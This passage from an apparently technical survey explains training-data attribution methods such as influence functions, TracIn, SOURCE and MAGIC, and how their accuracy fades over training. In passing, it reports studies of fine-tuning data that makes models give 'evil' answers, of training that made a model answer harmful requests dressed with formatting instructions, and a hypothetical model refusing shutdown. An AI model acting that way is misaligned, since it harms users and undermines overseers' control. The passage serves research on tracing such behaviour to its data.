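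The largest losses tended to occur where the original models were weakest. The correlation between original accuracy and extra loss was −0.78, so some of the damage may reflect preferences that are easy to disturb. The accuracy tests used new sentence pairs, but these came from the same templates as the pairs used for scoring.

Luo and colleagues deleted a similar share of fine-tuning data, also chosen with EK-FAC, and found only weak and inconsistent effects. Several differences could explain this. Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch, studied narrow grammatical preferences, and tested the models after 14 to 17 passes through the data. Removing a group of texts that a large model trained on only once might have much less effect.

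### Grouping documents by topic and format

Scores for single documents can be too noisy to interpret even when they are informative on average. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore averaged the scores over groups of similar documents. They studied OLMo 3 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute. A classifier sorted the model's web training documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups, such as question-and-answer forum pages about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million in total, and scored them with TrackStar.

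The queries came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science, one part of MMLU tests knowledge of social science, and another part tests knowledge of science and mathematics. For each benchmark, a group's score is the number of standard deviations its influence lies above or below the average group's. Across the 576 groups, the scores for ARC-Challenge and the two MMLU parts were similar, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86, but the scores for SocialIQA did not resemble any of them. The most influential group for SocialIQA was "literature" in the form of customer support, which had a negative score for the other three benchmarks.

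They then made the model unlearn certain documents by training it further to forget them. For each topic, they compared unlearning the highest-scoring documents with unlearning random documents on the same topic. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), a later version of the work, gives the figures in the table.

| Benchmark | Correlation with SocialIQA's profile | Score of "literature, customer support" | Median extra accuracy lost by unlearning high-scoring documents |
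|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | – | +16.00 | 1.60 points |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.06 | −7.31 | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −1.92 | −0.26 points |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.09 | −5.75 | 0.20 points |

The evidence is good for SocialIQA and weak for the other benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less harm than forgetting random ones. A coherent profile therefore doesn't guarantee that the high-scoring documents matter more than others on the same topic.

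The averages also don't show how much each group contributed in total. The largest group contains more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, but the sample included the same number of documents from most groups. A small group could have a very high average score but little effect on the model.

### Scoring against a concept

Another way to reduce noise is to change the query. The usual query is the loss on one text, so the score also reflects that text's incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that offered violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The standard scores pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and even food.

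Kowal and colleagues instead start with a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". They replace the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the model's activation along that direction, and leave the rest of the influence formula unchanged. In the revenge example, the training data that scored highest under this method was about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

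Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using four fine-tuning datasets that were half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or incorrect mathematics. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. Concept scores worked better than standard influence scores on all four datasets and took about the same time to compute. For 1,000 examples, concept scores took 1,170 seconds and standard influence scores took 1,161.

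A much simpler method, which took 57 seconds, uses no gradients and only measures how strongly each training example activates the concept. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the incorrect mathematics, whose connection with evil answers is less obvious. But it did best of the methods on a dataset of real conversations. Fine-tuning a related model, Qwen2-7B, on the 5% of conversations that this method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as using all of them, and reduced the evil rating from about 2.3 to 0.8.

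*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar result for a problem that arose in ordinary training. After training on 378,000 pairs of better and worse answers, OLMo 2 7B became more willing to answer harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers ranked the training pairs using the difference between the activations for the model's old and new answers. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than using rankings from a gradient method or a language-model judge. Both alternatives did better, though, when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

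Reversing which answer counted as better in the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. This supports the explanation that many of those pairs were mislabeled.

Concept methods work only if the researcher already knows which behaviour to look for. They also estimate what strengthens a concept in the model, whereas the leave-one-out effect is the change in loss on a particular output when a training example is removed.

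### Testing what a list suggests

A ranked list is best treated as a hypothesis about a kind of text and tested by changing the training data. For the shutdown dialogue, the hypothesis might be that stories about characters pleading to survive make a model more likely to refuse. A researcher could select such stories by their content, including ones with low scores, then train one model without them and another without an equal number of other stories of similar length. The researcher should test both models on new shutdown dialogues, since the original one helped to produce the hypothesis.

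If removing the stories has no effect, the model may be learning the same thing from other texts. Rewriting the stories so that the characters accept their fate would then test whether the model learns from their content.

Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU-hours to train 270 small models for their tests. For a large model, unlearning the text or repeating only fine-tuning is more practical, but neither shows what would have happened if the text had been missing from the start of pretraining.

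A text's absence from the list is weaker evidence than its presence. Matlin and colleagues scored less than 0.5% of the documents in OLMo 3's training data, so most documents could not have appeared. Even when a search scores every document, a low rank doesn't show whether an early document had little lasting effect or only a small gradient at the final checkpoint.

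## Following an example's effect through the training run

Training on a document changes the model's parameters by an amount that depends on the document's gradient at that step. Later steps can undo the change, leave it alone or enlarge it. A score computed only at the final checkpoint leaves out this history, so several methods follow the change from the step where it happened to the end of training.

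### Removing an example from one step

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, imagined repeating a training run with one example missing. The second run has the same starting parameters, batches, batch order and learning rates, but the missing example contributes nothing to any step. The other examples in its batch keep their usual weight. If the model goes through the data only once, the two runs use different data in only one step.

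The result is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, where the trajectory is the sequence of parameter values that the model passes through:

effect = query's loss at the end of the altered run − query's loss at the end of the original run

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Hara and colleagues and the name to Wang, Song and colleagues. The definition makes sense even if training stops long before it converges, but it describes only one run.

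### The unrolled formula

Estimating this effect without a second run means tracking the gap d between the two runs' parameters. Suppose the example appears at step s, in a batch of B examples, with learning rate ηₛ and gradient gₛ. The altered run misses the example's share of that step, so just afterwards the gap is

dₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ / B) gₛ

From then on both runs train on the same batches, but from slightly different parameters, so their gradients also differ slightly. If Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t, the difference between the gradients is about Hₜdₜ. Each later step therefore changes the gap to

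dₜ₊₁ ≈ dₜ − ηₜHₜdₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) dₜ

where I is the identity matrix. Applying this at every step up to the last one, n, and multiplying by the query's gradient q at the final parameters gives the unrolled formula:

score = (ηₛ / B) qᵀ (I − ηₙHₙ) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₂Hₛ₊₂) (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) gₛ

If the example appears in several epochs, each appearance adds a term of this kind. The score depends on when the model saw the example, because an earlier step has a different gradient, often a different learning rate, and more factors after it.

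In the earlier one-parameter model that saw the value 3 at its first and last steps, the product gives a gap of 0.3 × 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.033 for the first copy, which equals the change from skipping it. The formula is exact here because the loss has constant curvature, but in a neural network it is an approximation. It also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent. AdamW needs a corrected version because its running averages also carry part of the change forward.

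### Vanishing, lasting and growing effects

The long product is easier to understand one direction at a time. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.01, that 1,000 steps follow the example, and that the curvature in each direction stays constant. Each step then multiplies the gap in a direction with curvature σ by 1 − 0.01σ.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Gap after 1,000 steps, relative to the original |
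|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | About 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 90% |
| −1 | 1.01 | About 21,000 times as large |

In the steep direction, later batches move both runs towards the same point, and the example's effect disappears. In the nearly flat direction, they barely move either run, so most of the effect survives. Where the curvature is negative, the loss is shaped like the top of a hill, so two runs that start slightly apart move further apart, and the effect grows.

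A real gradient has components in many directions, so one document's effect can do all three at once. The part that survives, such as a lasting change in a flat direction, affects a query only if the query's loss depends on that direction.

The learning rate matters as much as the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the same 1,000 steps would leave 37% of the gap in the steepest direction. A long stretch of training at a low learning rate may therefore erase less of the gap than a short stretch at a high one.

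The gap in this example can't keep growing at the same rate, because the approximation fails once the two runs are far apart. Directions of high and low curvature also shift during training, so a change that starts in a flat direction may later lie in a steep one.

### Working backwards from the query

Hara and colleagues start with the query's gradient at the end of training and carry this vector backwards through the steps, because following examples forwards would take a separate calculation for each one. At each step, they score every example in the batch by taking the dot product of its gradient with the vector. They then multiply the vector by I − ηH and move to the previous step. One backward pass scores the whole training set for one query, and it requires only the Hessian's product with a vector, so they never have to compute the full Hessian.

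They tested the method on samples of 200 training examples from each of three datasets: census records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. They carried out the altered run for every example, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1. For small neural networks, the average tau was between 0.45 and 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for Koh and Liang's influence functions. For logistic regression, it was at least 0.93, compared with 0.70 to 0.85.

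The drawback is storage, because the backward pass needs the parameters at every step. Storing them for all 23,852 updates of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training would take about 95 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. Until 2024, the largest model analysed with exact unrolling had about 300,000 parameters.

Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last of 20 epochs. This worked about as well for finding images that harmed a classifier, but in the main test they also left the images out only during that epoch, so we can learn little from the result about examples seen early. The shortcut also can't score a document that the model saw once near the start.

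### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a much simpler method, TracIn. It measures how much the query's loss fell during the steps that used a given example. If every step uses one example, the amounts for all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss.

For a small step, the fall is approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. In their test on digits, the approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. To avoid retracing every step, the practical version adds up the same quantity at a few saved checkpoints:

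TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of ηᵢ qᵢᵀgᵢ

Here qᵢ and gᵢ are the gradients of the query and the training example at checkpoint i. The formula treats each example as if the model had trained on it once between every two consecutive checkpoints, so two copies of a document get the same score regardless of when the model saw them. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement, since another run would use a different order. But studying early examples requires knowing when the model saw each one, and the formula discards that information.

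Even a version that uses the correct step omits how an example changes all later steps. The next table shows the consequence in the one-parameter model for a query with the value 2.

| Position of the 3 | True effect of skipping it | Unrolled formula | Influence function | TracIn at the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.075 | 0.600 |
| Last step | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.075 | 0.226 |

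TracIn scores the first copy much higher because the model was still far from the query's value, so a single step reduced the error a lot. But without that step, later steps would have removed nearly all of the extra error, so the score overstates the first copy's effect on the final model. No steps follow the last copy, so its score is close to its true effect.

According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters through time, whereas earlier methods estimate what would happen if the training set changed. Pruthi and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that TracIn gives credit to each near-duplicate example, even when deleting one would change nothing.

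TracIn can also help find mislabelled data. In a test on a set of small photographs with 10% of the labels changed, the first fifth of TracIn's self-influence ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. A high TracIn score for an early document shows that training on it helped at the time, but the benefit may not have lasted.

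### Simulating the whole run

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, allow for later training by predicting the query's loss after every step:

loss after the step = α × loss before the step + β

The method learns each training example's contribution to α and β from earlier runs. Suppose the loss starts at 100 and two examples each halve it, the first to 50 and the second to 25. TracIn would attribute a drop of 50 to the first and 25 to the second, although removing either one would leave the final loss at 50.

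The order of the examples can also affect the final loss. Suppose the loss starts at 100, one example halves it, and another subtracts 10. The result is 40 if the halving comes first and 45 if it comes second. Each later step multiplies an early change in the loss by α, much as I − ηH multiplies the gap in the unrolled formula. TracIn corresponds to keeping α at 1.

For each of two tasks, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters, 32 times, each time on 64 examples drawn at random from 100. They fitted the simulator to 20 of the runs and used it to predict ten others. When fine-tuning changed only a small set of parameters, the predicted and actual final losses on the test questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 for both tasks. TracIn with ten checkpoints reached 0.45 on one task and 0.04 on the other. When fine-tuning changed the whole model, the simulator's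 correlations were lower, between 0.38 and 0.81 across two models and three tasks.

These correlations measure how well the simulator predicts which questions end with a high loss, not the effect of removing one example. The method also requires training on each example many times. The theoretical minimum is two steps per example, and Guu and colleagues used between 20 and 60. A pretraining run that uses each document once doesn't provide enough steps per example.

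### SOURCE

A method called SOURCE approximates unrolling from a handful of checkpoints. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide the run into segments and treat the curvature, the example's gradient and the learning rate as constant within each one. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, they calculate two quantities in each direction:

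share of an earlier change that survives the segment = exp(−ηKσ)

effect that an example builds up during the segment = (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ × its gradient / N

N is the number of examples in the data. An example's total effect is the sum of the effects it builds up in each segment, each multiplied by the shares that survive all the later segments.

In steep directions the build-up approaches 1/σ times the gradient, as in the classical formula. In flat directions it approaches ηK times the gradient, because there is too little time for the effect to grow further. Dividing the gradient by σ + λ, with λ = 1/(ηK), gives nearly the same result. SOURCE with one segment is therefore roughly an influence function whose damping depends on how long the model trained. For 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the damping is 0.1. In their work on ASTRA, Wang and colleagues found that stopping the solver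 early produces damping of the same form.

SOURCE can also use segments to treat training stages separately. To find how first-stage data affect the final model, it multiplies the effect built up in the first stage by the share that survives the second. Suppose the second stage has 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. In a direction where the second stage's loss has a curvature of 0.01, 90% of a change survives, but where the curvature is 1, only 0.005% does. An ordinary influence function has to pool the two datasets and assume that the final model is the best fit to both. That assumption is unlikely to hold if the second stage made the model forget some of the first.

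Bae and colleagues tested this case with handwritten digits rotated by five different angles. They trained a network on four of the angles, then on the fifth, and predicted how removing first-stage images would change the final network's results at the fifth angle. They ran a similar test with pictures in different styles. In both tests, SOURCE predicted the retraining results better than the other methods, and SOURCE scores from a single model were usually more accurate than the other methods' scores averaged over ten models. For networks trained for only three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE again did best.

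When the models were close to convergence, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except one, a ResNet-9 image classifier when scores were averaged over ten models. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters. All the methods were much less accurate when the test removed a single example instead of a large group.

With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions using EK-FAC. A version that needs less computation averages the parameters within each segment, so three segments take about three times as much. Some of the computation goes into curvature. A rival method, Hydra, avoids some of this work by setting all the later Hessians to zero. This is risky because Bae and colleagues found, in tests on images of clothing, that an accurate Hessian was important for good scores.

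SOURCE is less suited to studying early examples because it averages over all the places in a segment where an example could have appeared, so it can't distinguish the first document in a segment from the last. Shorter segments would help but require more checkpoints.

SOURCE also uses EK-FAC, whose curvature is never negative, so it can estimate that an effect shrinks or persists but never that it grows. The two-weight model from earlier had a direction with a true curvature of −1 and a Gauss-Newton curvature of 2. If both curvatures stayed constant, the gap would grow about 21,000 times over the 1,000 steps, but SOURCE would estimate that it shrinks to about two billionths of its original size.

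### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly. They give every training example a weight, which is 1 in the original run and 0 if the example is absent. The derivative of the final query loss with respect to one of these weights gives the rate at which the loss changes as that example is gradually removed. This derivative is a metagradient, a gradient taken through the whole training run.

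Like Hara and colleagues' method, MAGIC works backwards from the query, but at each step it differentiates the optimiser's actual update. With AdamW, this means differentiating through the running averages as well as the parameters. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC for imitation learning, describes how it avoids storing every state. It keeps a small number of checkpoints, and when the backward pass needs a state between two of them, it repeats the updates from the earlier one.

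In a simple version, one could save every hundredth state of a 10,000-step run, then repeat the run in blocks of 100 steps, from the last block to the first. This stores about 200 states at once instead of 10,000, but requires one extra run's worth of updates. MAGIC's scheme stores even fewer, because the number of states grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

Repeating the updates works only if they give the same result each time. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting parameters, the data order and all other random choices. This also removes seed noise from the comparison, so in principle a method can perfectly predict the effect of removing data. Averaging the predictions over several seeds would give the mean effect, from which the effect for one run can't be recovered.

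The tests of MAGIC removed a random 1% of the training data and repeated the run. The LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on small photographs and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The best earlier method scored about 0.25 on the photographs, and earlier methods did no better than guessing on Gemma. Part of this difference arises because the test measures predictions about one particular run, while the earlier methods were designed to predict an average over runs. But MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes well, not only their order.

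The derivative is exact, but using it to predict the effect of removing data still assumes that the effect is linear. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose to 20%.

Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On the photographs that was 15 minutes, far less than the earlier methods needed for a single query, but a thousand queries would take as much computation as several thousand training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by starting the backward pass from a weighted mixture of query gradients, so that one pass gives the same mixture of the queries' scores. The method then estimates the scores for every query from a limited number of well-chosen mixtures. It worked better than the available alternatives on a ResNet-9 and on a language model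 with 92 million parameters.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The method then can't attribute anything to the examples the model saw in those first steps.

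### A full training run from scratch

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tried MAGIC on a language model's whole training run. The model had 86 million parameters and trained for 30,518 steps on a mixture of web text and arithmetic problems. The calculation runs backward from the end of training, and the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step. At 0.5% per step, it would exceed the largest number in the usual 32-bit format after about 18,000 steps. An overflow ruins the scores of everything the model saw earlier in training, and almost 45% of the text blocks ended up without a usable score.

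Limiting the metagradient's size gave every block a score, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained models, so the true accuracy is uncertain, but it is probably far below the 0.96 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported.

Short stretches gave much better results. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 152 million parameters for another 100 steps from each of four checkpoints, and removed 1% of the blocks from those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four stretches and at least 0.99 in three. Where they also tested gradient dot products from a single checkpoint, those scores had an LDS near zero.

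These scores estimate an example's effect on the model at most 100 steps later. A high score in an early window doesn't show that the example still affects the finished model, so accurate scores over short windows can't replace an accurate calculation over the whole run.

The rankings were also specific to each run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks under different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, Spearman correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns across types of text were more stable, with worked arithmetic examples and simple sums over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in each setting.

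### What to save during training

Anyone who wants to use these methods later has to plan for them before training starts, because each one depends on different records.

| Method | Data order | Learning rates | Optimiser state | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact unrolling | Every batch | Every step | Needed for AdamW | Every step |
| TracIn | Not needed | At each checkpoint | Not needed | A few |
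| Simfluence | Every batch, in many runs | Not needed | Not needed | None, but it needs the query's loss throughout each run |
| SOURCE | Which data belonged to which stage | The average for each segment, and its number of steps | Needed to account for AdamW | A few from each segment (six in total in the tests) |
| MAGIC | Every batch | Every step | At every checkpoint | The starting point and a few others |

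MAGIC requires repeating the run exactly, so the records must include the state of the random-number generator, the code and its settings. Ideally, the repeat also uses the same kind of hardware. Deng and colleagues found that differences in computer arithmetic added relatively little error, and that a log of the run is enough to reproduce its batches and learning rates.

Lee and colleagues needed such records when their larger model's run reached a time limit after 88,788 of its 91,553 steps. They had saved the parameters, the optimiser state, the position in the data and the random-number generator's state, so they could continue the run as if it had not been interrupted. Preparing the data again took 2.35 hours, and the remaining training took 0.7 hours.

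The data order takes far less storage than the checkpoints. For OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, a list of the chunks in every batch would fit in less than 100 megabytes. One checkpoint with AdamW's running averages takes about 12 gigabytes, so saving one every 1,000 updates would need nearly 300 gigabytes. Researchers can recompute a missing checkpoint from an earlier one if the log is complete. But if they lose the data order and can't regenerate it from the seed, they can't work out when the model trained on a given document.

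## Why predictions get worse as more training follows

Unrolling follows an example's effect through every later training step, but its predictions get worse as more steps follow. Lee and colleagues found this even with exact derivatives. One cause is that runs with and without the example can drift too far apart for a straight-line estimate to be accurate. Another is that many methods use a formula for a different optimiser from the one that trained the model.

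### Five assumptions

In 2023, Schioppa and colleagues investigated why influence scores so often disagree with retraining. They listed five assumptions behind the scores and found a way to address the first four.

| Assumption | Problem in neural networks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is convex, so each weighting of the data gives one set of trained parameters | The loss has many low points | Follow the point of zero gradient nearest the trained model |
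| The Hessian has a stable inverse | Most of its eigenvalues are close to zero | Keep the leading directions (Arnoldi iteration) and hold the parameters fixed in the others |
| The path of training doesn't matter | Retraining may end at a different low point | Differentiate through the training steps |
| The effects of separate steps add up, as in TracIn | Removing an example changes every later step | Include the effect of each change on the steps after it |
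| The final parameters change in proportion to the example's weight | The two runs can drift far apart | None |

The third and fourth repairs lead to the unrolled formula, but they also expose the fifth problem. If the gradients stay roughly the same size and the learning rate is constant, TracIn's sum grows in proportion to the number of steps. Once the formula includes the effect of each change on later steps, the estimated change in the parameters can grow much faster.

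### How far two runs can drift apart

Schioppa and colleagues proved a limit on this growth for plain stochastic gradient descent. Two runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches, but one gives some examples an extra weight ε. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, then

distance between the runs ≤ C ε S (1 + e^(2AS))

Here Cε is the most that the extra weight can change the gradient at any step, and A bounds how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. The proof also requires both runs to stay within a bounded region. With learning rate η, the extra weight adds at most ηCε to the distance between the runs at each step, and the step multiplies the existing distance by at most 1 + ηA. Repeating this multiplication produces the exponential.

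The limit is very loose. With a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps and A equal to 1, it allows a distance of about 5 billion times Cε. A constant push would produce a distance of about 21,000 times Cε in a direction with a constant curvature of −1, and the distance would level off at Cε if the curvature were +1. The theorem therefore permits exponential growth but doesn't show that it happens.

Schioppa and colleagues took partly trained models and continued training them with and without extra weight on 16 examples. They used BERT, an early language model, learning to tell positive from negative film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), and a ResNet image classifier learning CIFAR-10. In both cases, the distance between the two versions of the model grew exponentially with the summed learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly.

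In the slower phase, the fitted growth rate for BERT was between 30 and 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At BERT's learning rate of 0.00001, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.3 to 3.7 every 1,000 steps. The growth rate also depended on ε, which is further evidence against the fifth assumption. If the parameters had changed in proportion to the weight, every value of ε would have given the same rate.

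A first-order estimate assumes that the two runs stay close enough for the same gradients and Hessians to describe both. A small ε doesn't guarantee this if training keeps enlarging the gap. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the loss (θ² − 1)²/4, which has a local maximum at 0 and minima at −1 and +1. The learning rate is 0.1. Training on one example moves θ from −0.01 to 0.01, and all later steps follow this loss.

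| Later steps | True difference in θ | Unrolled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 30 | 0.344 | 0.336 |
| 50 | 1.56 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.00002 |

The run with the example rolls into the right-hand valley, and the run without it rolls into the left-hand one. The derivative describes only tiny changes to the first run, which are too small to carry it over the hilltop. These changes all lead to the same valley, so after 100 steps the estimate is almost zero, even though the calculation is correct.

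However, a large difference in parameters doesn't always mean a large difference in behaviour. If a query's loss depended only on θ², the loss would be the same in both valleys, and the leave-one-out effect would be zero.

### Predictions that fade

Schioppa and colleagues next measured how long influence scores stay accurate. At one checkpoint, they computed a score for each pairing of 32 training examples with 16 test examples. For each training example, they continued training while giving it a small negative weight (−0.01), then compared the test losses with those of an unaltered run that used the same batches in the same order. After each step, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores and the changes in loss across all 512 pairs. They repeated the experiment 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet, with different examples each time.

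For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and stayed near zero. For the ResNet, it started much lower, peaking at about 0.3 for TracIn, and declined more slowly. It also declined for T5, which is another language model, and for a vision transformer, which classifies images. The optimiser seems to matter, because BERT's correlation fell more slowly with plain gradient descent than with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. Using three checkpoints for TracIn instead of one didn't help.

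Some low correlations have a simpler cause, the solver used to compute the inverse Hessian. When Schioppa and colleagues used conjugate gradient, the correlations stayed near zero throughout because that solver requires every curvature to be positive. Conjugate residual, a related solver without this requirement, gave useful scores in the early steps.

They call the decline "fading of influence", but the results show only that the predictions became less accurate. The effect on the test losses could still be large even when the correlation is near zero. The experiment also applied the negative weight at every step after the checkpoint, which differs from removing an early document from a single step.

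Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict only the first few steps of further training, and they suggest using the scores for that purpose. To correct a wrong prediction, they find the 50 training examples that most support it, change their labels to the test example's correct label, and train for up to 50 more steps with these examples added. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples with the wrongly predicted label. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only about 2% on average.

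SST-2 and CIFAR-10 have few labelling errors, so this usually meant giving the training examples false labels. A more realistic test used 14 misclassified comments from a dataset of toxic messages, each paired with a high-scoring training comment that appeared to be mislabelled. Training on that comment with its label corrected fixed the prediction after an average of 3.0 steps, compared with 5.1 for shuffled pairs. This shows that the finished model responds quickly to those examples, but not that they caused the original errors.

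### The wrong optimiser

Some of the error comes from the formula. In their 2026 study, Deng and colleagues divide the error of trajectory methods into three parts:

- Configuration error arises when the formula doesn't match the real training procedure, such as its optimiser, batches or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm error comes from approximations, mainly the straight-line estimate.
- System error comes from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat calculations exactly.

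The main configuration error is the optimiser, because many earlier methods unroll plain gradient descent even when the model trained with AdamW. Leaving out weight decay and some small corrections, AdamW's step is

step = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

The optimizer's running averages of the gradient and squared gradient carry the effect of removing an example into later steps. With the setting Deng and colleagues used for their largest model, 90% of a change in the average squared gradient remains after 100 steps.

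AdamW-influence tracks three gaps between the two runs: one in the parameters and one in each running average. This takes about three times as much memory and computation as the plain version. For larger models, the method tracks only a random subset of the parameters and averages the scores over ten subsets. A random projection wouldn't work because it mixes parameters that AdamW scales separately.

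Deng and colleagues compared the scores with the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects of 200 training examples in each of the two digit classifiers and 50 in each of the two language models. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Plain gradient-descent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
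| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A reverse test confirmed that the accuracy of the predictions depends on whether the formula matches the optimiser. When the fully connected network was trained with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the plain formula had a correlation of 0.71 and AdamW-influence only 0.05.

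Even with the right optimiser, the scores for the digit classifiers were poor at a learning rate of 10⁻³. The runs were also very short. The batch sizes imply 78 steps for the digit classifiers, 48 for GPT-2 and 64 for Llama, whereas OLMo 2 1B's mid-training alone has 23,852. The high correlations at the lowest rates also call for some caution, because in 78 steps at 10⁻⁵ AdamW can move each weight by only about 0.0008, so the network hardly changes.

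### Learning rate and steps remaining

After correcting for the optimiser, Deng and colleagues found that nearly all the remaining error in the fully connected network came from the straight-line estimate of the parameter change. This error grew with the learning rate, because larger steps make the approximation worse at each step. It also grew with the number of steps remaining after the example, because the errors accumulate.

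Examples in the same batch all have the same number of training steps after them, so comparing results across batches shows the effect of the remaining steps. Near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates. For earlier batches, which had more steps after them, the rankings were less accurate and the errors in the estimated parameters were larger.

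For GPT-2 with text blocks of 256 tokens, doubling the training data from about 131,000 to 262,000 tokens doubles the run from 48 steps to 96. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33, but at 10⁻⁵ it fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. Judging how reliable a score is therefore requires knowing both the number of remaining steps and the learning rates at those steps.

Deng and colleagues also derived an error proxy, which estimates how large the error will be for each example without retraining. Let d be the estimated gap between the two runs' parameters at some later step, H the Hessian for that step's batch, and vᵢ the average squared gradient for parameter i. Up to a constant factor, the error that the step adds for that parameter is

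learning rate × ( ‖d‖² / √vᵢ + (Hd)ᵢ² / vᵢ )

The first term appears because the gradient changes nonlinearly with the parameters. The second appears because AdamW divides by a running average that differs between the two runs. Adding up these errors over the later steps gives the total error for each parameter.

Both terms grow with the square of the gap. If the gap becomes ten times as large, each step adds a hundred times as much error, so the error also grows relative to the effect it distorts.

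To test the proxy, they retrained both digit classifiers without each of 4,992 training images in turn, at two learning rates. The Spearman correlation between the proxy and the actual size of the error ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. The simplified version they tested assumes that later steps carry old errors forward unchanged, an assumption that may fail in longer runs. It also estimates only the size of an error and not its direction, so it can flag an unreliable score but can't correct it.

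The same trade-off appeared when they used the scores to choose training data. At each step, they scored 64 candidate images by their estimated effect on the validation loss a few steps later, and trained on the best 32. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. The best distance was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. They didn't test distances beyond 25 steps, so the best distance at 10⁻⁴ could be longer.

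### Larger effects that are harder to predict

These results suggest that removing an early example may change the final parameters more, and less predictably, than removing a late one. If later training widens the gap between the runs with and without the example, the example's true effect on the parameters grows, but the error of a linear estimate grows faster. A poor prediction score for an early example is therefore not evidence that its effect has disappeared.

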